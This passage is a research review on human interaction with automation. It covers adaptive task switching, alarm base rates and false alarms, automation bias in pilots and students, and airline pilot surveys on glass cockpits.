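Farrell and Lewandowsky's computer simulation offers an explanation for both the improvement and its fading. The simulated operator learns not to respond to faults that the automation corrects. Having to respond during manual control restores the response, which weakens again once the automation resumes. Consistent with this, Morrison and two co-workers reported in their summary of the experiments that detection declined after the manual period at about the same rate as it had at the beginning.

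Attention could produce the same pattern. Operators who are solely responsible for the gauges for ten minutes get into the habit of looking at them, and the habit may fade when their other tasks seem more pressing again. Expectations may also matter. People who monitor by hand see every fault, not just those the software misses, so they may conclude that faults are common and look more often until they learn otherwise.

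An additional group could help separate these explanations. Its members would watch the gauges for ten minutes while every fault stayed visible, but press no keys. If manual control works by restoring a practised response, they should improve little or not at all. If it works by changing attention or expectations, they should improve about as much as people who did the task.

### Switching every few seconds

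An operator's workload can change in much less time than a ten-minute cycle. *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), a collection of papers from a conference held that year, includes a test of very short cycles by Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues. Nine graduate students tracked a target while counting high-pitched tones. Control of the tracking passed between the student and the computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

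| Time between switches | Average tracking error | Error shortly after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10.9 | 23.3 |
| 30 seconds | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 60 seconds | 14.0 | 17.8 |

The fastest cycle produced the best average tracking but the worst tracking shortly after a handover. Students reported a significantly lower workload with the 60-second cycle than with the shorter ones. In the 15-second condition, the P300, the brain response associated with perception and thinking, was weaker around the switches. Hadley and colleagues concluded that the switches themselves were demanding and that students made up for this by working harder. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley had found the same combination of better tracking and higher workload.

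Choosing a cycle length by average performance is therefore risky. A pilot who gets control back in the middle of a steep turn must fly accurately in the first few seconds, which is when the students on the fastest cycle did worst. The theory behind the Navy program predicted that rapid switching would harm performance, and these results support that prediction for the moments after a switch, but not for performance overall.

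### Who should decide when to switch

Hilburn and colleagues, writing in Morrison's collection, tested the common preference for letting the operator control the automation. Participants did the monitoring and fuel tasks by hand in four 20-minute sessions. In two of them, they could hand tracking to the computer whenever they liked, for two minutes at a time. In the other two, the computer gave a warning and then took over tracking at the times another participant had chosen, whether or not help was needed. This is called a *yoked* design.

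Yoking ensures that both kinds of session contain the same number of switches. In a preliminary analysis, performance was slightly worse with automation in both, but the drop was smaller when participants made the choice themselves. They switched 3 to 10 times per session, and more switching was associated with worse performance on every measure.

However, the comparison put computer control at a disadvantage. People who choose when to get help can ask for it when the work is difficult, while their yoked partners get it at those same times, whether or not they need it then. A system that measured the partner's own workload might do much better. The experiment shows at most that people get help at better times when they choose the times themselves than when they follow someone else's schedule.

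The link between frequent switching and poor performance has several possible causes. People who were already doing badly may have asked for help more often. Each handover also lasted two minutes, so more switching meant more time under automation, which may itself have affected performance.

A follow-up by the same researchers combined consent with the 57% rule for returning the gauges. Some participants had to take the gauges back when their detection rate fell too low, others could refuse, and a third group took them back on a schedule. Early results again showed improvement after manual control but no clear advantage for any of the three arrangements. This analysis was also unfinished.

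Kaber and Riley compared orders with suggestions in a small experiment in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection. Students had to remove coloured squares from a radar-like screen before the squares collided or reached the centre. They could choose and remove the squares by hand, or share the choice with a computer that removed them automatically. They also monitored a gauge, and the computer used their success at this to estimate how much attention they had to spare. When their performance on the gauge task fell more than 20% below their normal level, a message told them to use the automation. When it recovered, another told them to return to manual control. One group had to obey these messages and the other could ignore them.

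Both groups removed more squares with the automation. Under manual control, the group that had to obey did better than the group that could choose. It also did better on the gauge while the automation was on. Kaber and Riley suggested that the students who could choose used attention to decide whether to follow each suggestion. Those students also seemed to see little need to return to manual control.

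This result supports the long-standing concern that asking a busy operator for consent adds to the operator's workload. But only six students took part in the full comparison, and the messages appeared on the same screen as the gauge. Students who had to obey the messages had an extra reason to look at that screen, which could have improved their gauge scores even if their workload was no different.

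Operators who can choose whether to use automation may also refuse useful help. In a British case study in the same collection, two experienced naval officers and two people without naval experience defended a group of simulated ships against 44 threats in half an hour. Each did one scenario entirely by hand and another in which they could pass threats to a computer that assigned the weapons. Both officers suffered fewer hits when they had this option, and more of the weapons they assigned by hand reached their targets. One of the two without naval experience never used the computer because he thought he could do the job better himself, and he did no better with the option than without it. Four participants are too few to measure the problem, so the study serves only as an illustration.

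A person's general desire for control might predict such refusals. Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo chose 64 students with high or low scores on a questionnaire about desire for control and asked them to plan trips with a commercial computer program. A talking "computer partner" helped them, but it was actually an experimenter in the next room playing recorded replies while an assistant worked the mouse. The partner took over a step whenever the student had neither spoken nor pressed a key for 30 seconds.

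Desire for control had no effect on how many tasks the students completed, whereas restrictions on communication with the partner lowered their efficiency by over 20%. Students who scored high on desire for control did enjoy the session less than the others when they could not talk to the partner at all. An operator may therefore dislike a system without performing worse with it, at least for an hour or so. But the partner in this experiment stepped in only when the student was idle or stuck. Taking control from a pilot who is actively flying might provoke a stronger reaction.

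### Handing over part of a task

Partition, which automates only part of a task, should help the operator keep track of what is happening. In an experiment reported in Morrison's collection, Gluckman, Carmody and others compared automating a whole task with automating part of it. Most of the ten participants were inexperienced at flying. When monitoring was partly automated, the computer corrected gauges that went too high and the participant corrected those that went too low. When fuel management was partly automated, the computer ran all the pumps except the two for emergency transfers between the main tanks.

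The researchers used tracking, which participants always did by hand, to measure how much attention each arrangement freed. Tracking improved significantly only when the computer ran the whole fuel system. Partial fuel automation produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance, and automating the gauges had no effect. Monitoring the gauges may have been so easy that automating it freed little attention.

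Splitting the gauge task seems to have been a bad idea. Participants rated their workload higher than they did when the computer took the whole task, probably because they now had to notice each fault and then work out whether they or the computer should handle it. The program's design guidelines included a warning that dividing simple tasks in this way increases workload. The warning goes beyond the data, because the ratings were not significantly higher than with no automation.

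The researchers were also trying out a second rating scale, on which participants compared the tasks with each other. This scale produced a very different order, with full manual control among the least demanding conditions and full automation of the fuel system among the more demanding. Participants answered different questions on the two scales, so the results need not agree, but the disagreement weakens any conclusion about workload from this study.

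How well partial automation works also depends on how good the computer is at its part. In a study in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, Krahl, LoVerde and Scerbo had 36 students share a tracking task with a partner, with one controlling horizontal movement and the other vertical. Some students worked with another student, and others with a computer that replayed the movements of either a skilled or an unskilled person. Either partner could ask for full control of the next round, but got it only after outperforming the other in the previous one.

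Students with a skilled computer partner did fairly well from the start and stayed at that level, while those with an unskilled partner started badly and improved. All the students saw only a joint score. Their errors were larger than in an earlier study by two of the same researchers, in which people also saw their own scores. Krahl and colleagues argued that people who share a task need to know how well they are doing their own part, because otherwise they can't tell whether they or the computer caused a poor result.

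The display can also make a handover easier. Morrison and his co-workers summarise a 1992 Navy study by Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez of *direct manipulation* displays, which let operators act on pictures of the things they control instead of working through codes or menus. Returning to manual control generally affected operators with these displays less than those with more complicated ones. Designers could make this change to static automation too.

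### Switching on brain signals

Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA built a system that moves tasks according to the operator's brain activity. It calculates an index of engagement from the strength of three kinds of brain wave:

*E* = 20β / (α + θ)

Beta waves (β) are relatively fast and increase when a person is alert. Alpha (α) and theta (θ) waves are slower and are stronger when a person is relaxed or drowsy. If beta, alpha and theta make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the measured activity, the index is 20 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 5. If beta rises to 30% and alpha and theta together fall to 70%, the index rises to about 8.6.

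With *negative feedback*, the system returns work to the operator when the engagement index falls and automates work when it rises, so each switch counteracts the change. With *positive feedback*, it does the opposite, which pushes engagement further in the same direction. Only negative feedback would make sense in a cockpit, but comparing the two shows whether the index responds to the switches. If it does, negative feedback should cause more switching, because it keeps driving the index back across the threshold.

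Eischeid, Scerbo and Freeman found this pattern in a version of the system described in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection. The computer could take over all of a tracking task or only one direction of movement. Among 24 students, negative feedback produced an average of 56.8 switches and positive feedback 53.7. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it shows only that the loop worked as intended. Frequent switching can be tiring, as the 15-second cycles suggest, so a brain-driven system has to help enough to make up for the effort its switches cause.

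Physical measures of effort also don't always match what operators report. Hilburn and colleagues measured air traffic controllers' pupils, which widen slightly with mental effort, in a simulation where pilots chose their own routes. Pupil size gave weak evidence that the work was easier when aircraft announced their manoeuvres in advance, but in heavy traffic controllers reported less effort without the announcements. A system that gave help based on pupil size would therefore have done so at different times from one that used the controllers' ratings.

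### Help when the work is hard

The designer of a system that responds to workload must decide whether it should react to the level of demand or to sudden increases in it. Hancock and Williams, in Morrison's collection, tested the effects of both on 15 students. The students worked at a low, medium or high level of demand for 100 seconds and then faced an increase of varying size. Their performance and workload ratings depended mainly on the total demand and much less on the size of the increase. This supports triggering on the level of demand, although Hancock and Williams cautioned that their increases may have been too small to have a clear effect.

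Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested the timing of automated help on 24 pilots from Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, in a study published in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection. In a simulated one-hour flight, the tracking task was hard for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and hard again for the last 20, like take-off, cruise and landing. The software monitored the engines but sometimes missed a fault. During the two hard phases, one group of eight pilots got an altitude hold, so they had to track only sideways. In the easy phase, they monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. A second group got the altitude hold in the easy phase and monitored the engines by hand in the hard ones. The third group did neither.

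The well-timed group did better than the others on all three tasks, reported a lower workload and caught far more of the automation's failures. The badly timed group did no better than pilots who got neither measure and sometimes did worse, so adaptive automation can evidently be useless when badly timed.

The groups differed in more than timing. The well-timed group had the altitude hold for 40 minutes and the badly timed group for only 20. The badly timed group also had to monitor the engines by hand in both hard phases, while the well-timed group did so for ten minutes in all. Some of the well-timed group's benefit may have come from having more help and less extra work.

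The experiment also had no group of pilots with the altitude hold switched on for the whole hour, which would have been the most useful comparison for a designer. Such a group would have had help in both hard phases without any switching. If it had tracked as well and reported as little workload, the case for adaptive automation would have depended on the return of the engine task, which a simple timetable can arrange. The system also did not measure workload; the researchers knew in advance when the flight would be hard and scheduled the help accordingly. Planners could do the same for a routine flight but not for combat.

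In a 1997 experiment summarised by Parasuraman and his co-authors, Hilburn and others studied air traffic controllers using the Descent Advisor, a program that works out efficient paths for descending aircraft. Physical measures showed a lower workload when the program was available only in heavy traffic than when it was available all the time or only in light traffic. This is direct evidence that adaptive automation can reduce experienced professionals' workload more than static automation does, but a lower workload does not guarantee that aircraft are safer or arrive sooner.

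Even the experiments with pilots and controllers covered only brief use of unfamiliar equipment. This short exposure matters because practice changed the results in the one study that tracked practice closely. The students who alternated every ten minutes had lost most of the benefit of automation after their first half-hour session. Someone who works with an adaptive system for months might also lose the benefit, or might learn to anticipate the switches and benefit more. Testing this would require a trial in which operators use both adaptive and good static automation until they are familiar with both.

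## Experiments with alarms and automated advice

An adaptive system changes who does a task, while an alarm or advisory program leaves the task with the operator and supplies information that the operator can believe, check or ignore. In experiments, people have ignored good aids and followed bad advice, sometimes in very similar tasks. The results depend heavily on the kind of errors the aid makes and when the operator sees its answer.

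### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a dangerous condition exists in 1 of every 1,000 checks a machine makes. The alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous cases (its *hit rate*) and in 1% of the safe ones (its *false-alarm rate*). In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 dangerous cases and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

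*P* = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *P* is the probability that an alarm is real, *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the *base rate*, or how often the danger occurs. Raising the hit rate to 100% hardly changes *P*, which stays at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises *P* to about 50%. When a danger is rare and the detector has a high hit rate, about half the alarms are real if the false-alarm rate equals the base rate. An alarm for something that happens once in a million checks would therefore need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half its alarms to be real.

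Developers and operators can disagree about the same device when the event it detects is rare. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the example of a scanner that checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It detects 90 of the 100 and raises a false alarm for only 5% of the harmless items, which looks good in a test report. But 5% of the 10,000 harmless items is 500, so only 90 of the 590 alarms, about 15%, are real. Drivers with collision warnings have the same problem. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, engineers have built sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would be real.

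Ignoring such an alarm is sometimes reasonable. In the first example, an operator who responds to every alarm makes 999 needless responses, while one who ignores every alarm misses 99 dangers. Responding is better only if a missed danger does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless response. Some operators can also check before acting. The alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 9%, so a quick check after an alarm is ninety times as likely to find something as a check at a random moment, though it will usually find nothing.

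A second machine can do some of this checking. In Cazares's example, the 590 suspect items go through a more expensive scanner, which raises the alarm for 88 of the 90 with explosives and only 20 of the 500 without. As a result, 81% of the final alarms are real, but the number of missed threats rises from 10 to 12. The example also depends on the second scanner working well on the items the first wrongly flagged, which may not happen if both rely on the same features.

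Designers can also trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence the alarm requires. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which the setting that gave the alarm its best score on its own did not give the best score for the alarm and the operator together.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

The alarm in the first example is usually wrong when it sounds but almost never wrong when it is silent. It misses 1 danger in 100,000 checks, so only 1 of its 98,902 silences is wrong. A sensible operator would trust its silence but be suspicious when it sounds.

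In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning from reliance on its silence. Meyer's example was a cockpit warning of ice in the carburetor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by treating the ice when the warning appears, and relies on its silence by not worrying about ice at other times. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are real, and reliance only on how often silence is correct.

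*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people's compliance with an aid is independent of their reliance on it. The experiment also appeared as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In each of 80 trials, the gauge had an even chance of going out of its safe range. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one that spoke a word when the gauge went out of range. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials, but one aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses. Dixon and colleagues told participants which kind of error to expect.

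| Aid | Alarms that were real | Silences that were correct | Average time to respond when the alarm was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |

People whose aid missed faults still responded to its alarms as fast as people with a perfect aid. But they stopped assuming that no alarm meant no fault, and caught 95% of the faults it missed. People whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond as those with a perfect aid, and were worse at detecting faults than people with no aid.

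False alarms also seemed to make participants rely less on the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any fault or alarm. The group with false alarms averaged 243, significantly worse than the group with the perfect aid, although in both groups silence always meant that there was no fault. Participants with false alarms were apparently looking at the gauge when they didn't need to. The group with misses averaged 182, but the difference between this group and the one with false alarms could have been due to chance. The evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses therefore comes mostly from the gauge task.

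Participants may have had good reason to look at the gauge early. The aid prone to false alarms sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so they could be fairly sure that they would soon have to judge an alarm, and looking ahead would have prepared them. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that the group responded slowly when the alarm came. They also suggested that constant alarms are themselves distracting, or that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and lose confidence in the whole device.

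In a 2012 experiment described in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made "no alarm" as noticeable as an alarm by giving each its own cue. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red cue meant that the digit was probably there and a green cue meant that it probably wasn't. After each image, participants learned whether they had been right. For two of the groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time, but red cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Of these two groups, only the one with the more accurate red cues gave the green cues measurable weight. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no such effect on how people responded to red ones.

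Unequal visibility cannot explain that result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people may pay more attention to alarms than to all-clears even when both are equally visible, or may fear missing a threat so much that any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear.

Other experiments suggest that misses can matter more than false alarms. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which unchecked compliance with alarms fell by about 25% when the share of real alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Unchecked reliance on silence fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. The two changes are closer in relative terms, because false alarms tripled from 10% to 30% of all alarms, while misleading silences went from 2% to 7% of all silences, a rise of three and a half times. People may respond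 to how often they encounter an error relative to what they are used to. Designers will probably have to test a particular alarm at realistic rates to find out which error is worse for it.

### When operators can check an alarm

Someone who can't check an alarm has to guess. Many people respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be real, which is called *probability matching*. If 70% of alarms are real and both kinds of error are equally serious, a person who responds to every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

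Others respond to almost every alarm or almost none. Schuler reviews four experiments that Manzey and others published in 2014, in which participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. When they had no way to check the alarms, most participants responded to at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. They ignored nearly all alarms only in conditions where half or fewer were real. Doing so would minimize the expected harm in those conditions if ignoring a real alarm and responding to a false one were equally serious.

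Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data, and this benefit remained when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. The "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms, therefore depends on whether they have the means and time to check, as well as on the alarm's accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss and others in which telling people how trustworthy the alarm was also reduced the effect.

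### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the opposite problem. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier used the term *omission error* for missing a problem that the aid does not report, and *commission error* for following the aid's wrong advice.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured how often people missed events an aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong advice. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map always were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice about another six.

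Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The difference on unannounced events is striking because the test was lenient. Skitka counted any response as a success, even pressing the wrong button.

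The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. On the 88 events where it was right, students who had it responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students working alone. Over all 100 events, students with the aid made about 11 errors, compared with 16 for those without it. If every error were equally serious, removing the aid would have made performance worse, so the misuse was in failing to check the aid rather than in using it.

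Moray's objection to the complacency experiments could apply here as well, since checking takes attention and the aided students may have sensibly used theirs for something else. But they tracked the target no better than the other group and found the session just as difficult. Checking less had no visible benefit, which makes a deliberate and efficient tradeoff less likely.

Trust in the aid doesn't clearly explain the students' errors. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who estimated a higher error rate for the aid made fewer errors themselves, as one would expect, but Skitka treats the higher estimates as a sign of confidence in the aid and calls the pattern contradictory. The correlation doesn't establish the cause. Distrust may have led students to check the aid more, but checking more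 would also have exposed more of its errors and lowered their opinion of it.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka and Mosier had proposed three explanations for such errors, which were this loss of responsibility, the mental effort people save by using the aid's answer instead of looking for evidence, and their tendency to treat the computer as an authority. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warned that calling such errors "over-reliance" can mislead investigators about the causes, so that they recommend training that addresses only some of those causes.

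### Pilots and the false fire warning

Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point, the crew alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

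The questionnaire shows that the pilots knew the right procedure, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the error. People's stated rules may also be poor predictors of what they do. In a separate study mentioned in the same article, 75% of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Paper checklists may have led crews to look at the instruments themselves.

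Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots' memories of such decisions could also be wrong. They tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in flights where they could make both kinds of error. When describing how they had reached a decision, some pilots "remembered" seeing the signs they would have expected, although those signs had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports after an incident that the instruments confirmed the warning may therefore be mistaken.

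### Accountability, training and a second person

The pilot experiment also tested whether making people accountable would reduce the errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect, but pilots who said they personally felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this link only after the experiment, and pilots who are careful by temperament may both feel more accountable and check more, so the finding does not show that a company could produce the same benefit by instilling that feeling.

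Skitka tested three other remedies on 144 students, who used the same simulation alone or in pairs. The person in the role of pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The copilot was also responsible for watching the displays and had multiplication problems to solve. Some participants learned that they *could* check the aid's advice, others learned that they *must*, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every piece of advice.

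| Training | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check the advice | 3.84 |
| Must check the advice | 3.31 |
| Learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only learning about the errors helped, and participants who did so still followed 43% of the wrong prompts. Neither the instruction to check nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the measures reduced this number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same results in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

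Training may have helped with only one of the errors because the two require different precautions. Wrong advice appears at a specific moment, so a person who remembers the training knows when to check the gauges. To catch an event the aid doesn't announce, the person has to keep scanning throughout the session while also tracking a target. If people miss events because the tasks compete for their attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, warning them about this error doesn't give them more attention to divide between the tasks.

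It is more surprising that a second person didn't help, because two people who each independently missed 40% of events would both miss only 16% of them. However, the copilots in this experiment were busy with arithmetic, and each person may have left the watching to the other. Psychologists call this tendency to make less effort in a group *social loafing*. The result applies best to crews where both people have other work. A colleague whose only job is to check the aid might do much better.

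### Answering before or after the aid

The students in Skitka's experiments followed an aid that was usually right even when reliable gauges contradicted it. By contrast, Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students refused help from an aid that performed better than they did. In the experiment by Moes and others, 67% of students refused the aid's help. In a related study by Dzindolet and others, so did 81% of the students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were.

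In the related study, participants decided whether a soldier was hiding in each of 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base. Each photograph appeared for about three quarters of a second. Participants gave their answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the answer of a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned the picture for a human shape. At the end, they could earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. They had to choose in advance whether their own decisions or the detector's would count.

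In another experiment with the same kind of photographs, participants saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was right 60, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants made errors 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people tend to misuse an aid when they see its answer first and to disuse it when they see its answer only after committing to their own.

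The order may matter because an answer that comes first can replace the person's own search, as Mosier and Skitka proposed. If the person has already answered, the aid saves no effort, and any disagreement may look like the aid's mistake. About a quarter of the students who refused the detector said they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Lee and Moray used the same comparison between trust and self-confidence to predict the use of automatic controllers.

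The evidence for misuse when the aid answers first is weaker than it appears from the two percentages. Some photographs are hard for both people and programs, so participants would probably have made more errors on the ones the detector got wrong even without seeing its answer. The percentages also don't account for how often the detector was wrong. If the percentages were the same for every group, 100 photographs with a 90% accurate detector would produce about 3 errors in which the person shared the detector's mistake (27% of 10) and 12 in which the person rejected a correct answer (13% of 90), so disuse would be the larger problem. Shared mistakes would outnumber rejected correct answers only if the detector was right less than about two thirds of the time.

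The two experiments also measured different things. When the detector answered first, the researchers counted errors on each photograph. When it answered last, they recorded a single decision about whose answers would earn coupons, and participants could not revise an answer after seeing the detector's. Order is therefore only one of the differences that could have produced the opposite results. A cleaner test would show people the detector's answer before or after they gave their own, let everyone make a final decision on each photograph, and include a group with no detector.

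Disuse also occurs when the aid answers first. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the coloured cues before the image, and they would have done better by following the cues and ignoring the images. With the most accurate cues, this would have given a sensitivity score of about 3.0, but participants reached 2.4 in their last session. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar result for an aid that gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. People combined the aid's information with their own far less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

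Skitka's participants had more reason to accept the aid's answer than people judging a single image, because they were also tracking a target and each prompt they accepted saved them a look at the gauges. People judging an image have no other task and have already seen the evidence. This difference in effort could explain much of the contrast between following bad advice and refusing good advice, whatever the order.

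### How reliance changes with reliability

Schuler combined many experiments to see whether people generally adjust to an aid's quality, searching more than 20,000 records and finding 22 suitable works from 1996 to 2021. In all of them, participants used an imperfect alarm or diagnostic aid while doing a second task. Schuler separated *blind* responses, in which people followed the aid without checking, from those in which they looked at the underlying evidence.

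| Change in the aid | Followed without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more of the alarms are real | up about 7 points | down about 5 points |
| 10 percentage points more of the silences are correct | up about 9 points | down about 9 points |

People rely more on better aids, and the change is large. The slopes for alarms and silences did not differ significantly, so the combined data do not support a general claim that people are more sensitive to one kind of error. The figures for checking are less certain because they come from only three works for alarms and two for silences. An average across experiments also does not show that some people follow every alarm or none.

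In Schuler's own laboratory experiment, 125 participants in five groups learned from feedback after each trial and adjusted separately to the quality of the alarms and the quality of the silences. This is close to what Meyer recommends, and it differs from the spillover that Dixon and Wiczorek and their colleagues found. Participants also gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to spend more time on a tracking task. Judged on threat detection alone, they would have seemed to rely on the aid too much.

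In *Separation Management*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies that compared people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They estimated that an aid improves performance if it is right more than about 65% of the time, but the studies varied so much that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 72%. They found no dependable relationship between how much an aid helped and the share of alarms that were real.

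Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. They found that whether the program passed the 65% mark depended on how they counted the pairs of aircraft it correctly did not flag. It passed easily if every such pair counted as a success, but failed if none did.

The base rate explains the discrepancy. The alarm in the first example is right in 99% of all checks, though 91% of its alarms are false. A broken alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9%. Overall accuracy is a fair measure in a laboratory where half the trials contain a fault, but it is nearly useless for a danger that rarely occurs. An airline or a hospital therefore can't use the 65% figure to judge whether its staff will benefit from a particular alarm.

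### Advice from AI systems

Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed research on automation bias in people who make decisions with AI systems. The early experiments suggest what to look for when the advice comes from a language model, but their results may not apply directly. Skitka's participants had gauges they knew were correct, so following a prompt that contradicted the gauges was clearly an error. Someone who asks a language model about an unfamiliar point of law may have no comparably reliable way to check the answer. In that case, following a wrong answer is automation bias only if the person could have found better evidence with reasonable effort.

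A language model can also give reasons for its answer, whereas the contrast detector showed only "present" or "absent". Reasons may help a person spot a mistake, or may make a wrong answer more convincing. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some people only the answer and others the answer with reasons, and by including both right and wrong answers. It would also need a group working without the model, because people might make the same error as the model only because the question is hard.

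### Single decisions and small stakes

Many of the clearest examples of disuse come from a decision that participants made only once, but people who use an aid repeatedly can change their minds. Schuler describes a 2023 experiment by Hutchinson and others in which participants identified vessels with an aid that was right 60% or 90% of the time. They used it too little at first and adjusted slowly as they gained experience. A student who refuses the contrast detector after one session might accept it after a month, particularly if they keep seeing it do better.

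The students also had little to lose. If a student were right about 80% of the photographs and the detector about 90%, choosing the detector would earn an average of one extra coupon, worth 50 cents, over ten trials. A student might give that up for the satisfaction of being paid for their own work. Skitka's participants were earning course credit, and missing a gauge had no consequences.

Pilots in a simulator take the task more seriously, but they also know that experimenters tend to make things go wrong. An engine fire is extremely rare on a real flight but fairly likely in a study of how pilots handle emergencies, so by Bayes' rule the same fire message is much more believable in the simulator. A pilot who acts on it at once may be responding partly to that higher base rate. Still, the pilots had five other indicators they could have checked. To find out how often crews would skip those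 checks on real flights, researchers would need to present a false warning after hundreds of uneventful hours.

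## Surveys, accident reports and records of use

Airline pilots use the same automation for years under company rules. When researchers asked about it, the pilots gave reasons for relying on it or switching it off that the experiments had left out.

### Two surveys of airline pilots

Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) contains two studies of pilots who flew airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials and a flight management computer can guide the aircraft along its route. In the first, Earl Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses worked with NASA to follow Continental Airlines pilots who were learning to fly the Boeing 757. The pilots completed questionnaires on the first day of training (147 pilots), a few months after training (102) and about a year after they began flying the aircraft (99).

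The second study was a single survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation. The bureau distributed about 5,000 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got 1,268 back.

| View | Pilots who agreed |
|---|---|
| They prefer to fly part of every trip by hand to keep up their skills | 85% |
| Automation still sometimes surprises them | 61% |
| Their manual skills have declined since they began flying these aircraft | 43% |
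| The automated systems sometimes take over command of the aircraft | 16% |
| Automation has gone too far | 10% |

Most pilots broadly approved of the automation but were sometimes surprised by it. In a typical surprise, the autopilot changes mode and the aircraft no longer climbs or descends as the pilot expects. Airbus pilots reported surprises more often than Boeing pilots, but they also had less experience on their aircraft, averaging 1,789 hours compared with 2,379.

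Pilots returned a quarter of the forms, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. However, the bureau compared ten of the answers with those Wiener collected from 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987, and found similar attitudes. That makes it less likely that the results reflect one unusual group, although both surveys depended on volunteers.

In the Continental study, experience seems to have reduced both pilots' fears about automation and their enthusiasm for it. Before training, 43 of the 102 pilots who answered twice worried that automation would make them lose their flying skills. A few months after training, only 28 did. The number who thought automation made flying safer and more efficient also fell, from 81 to 72.

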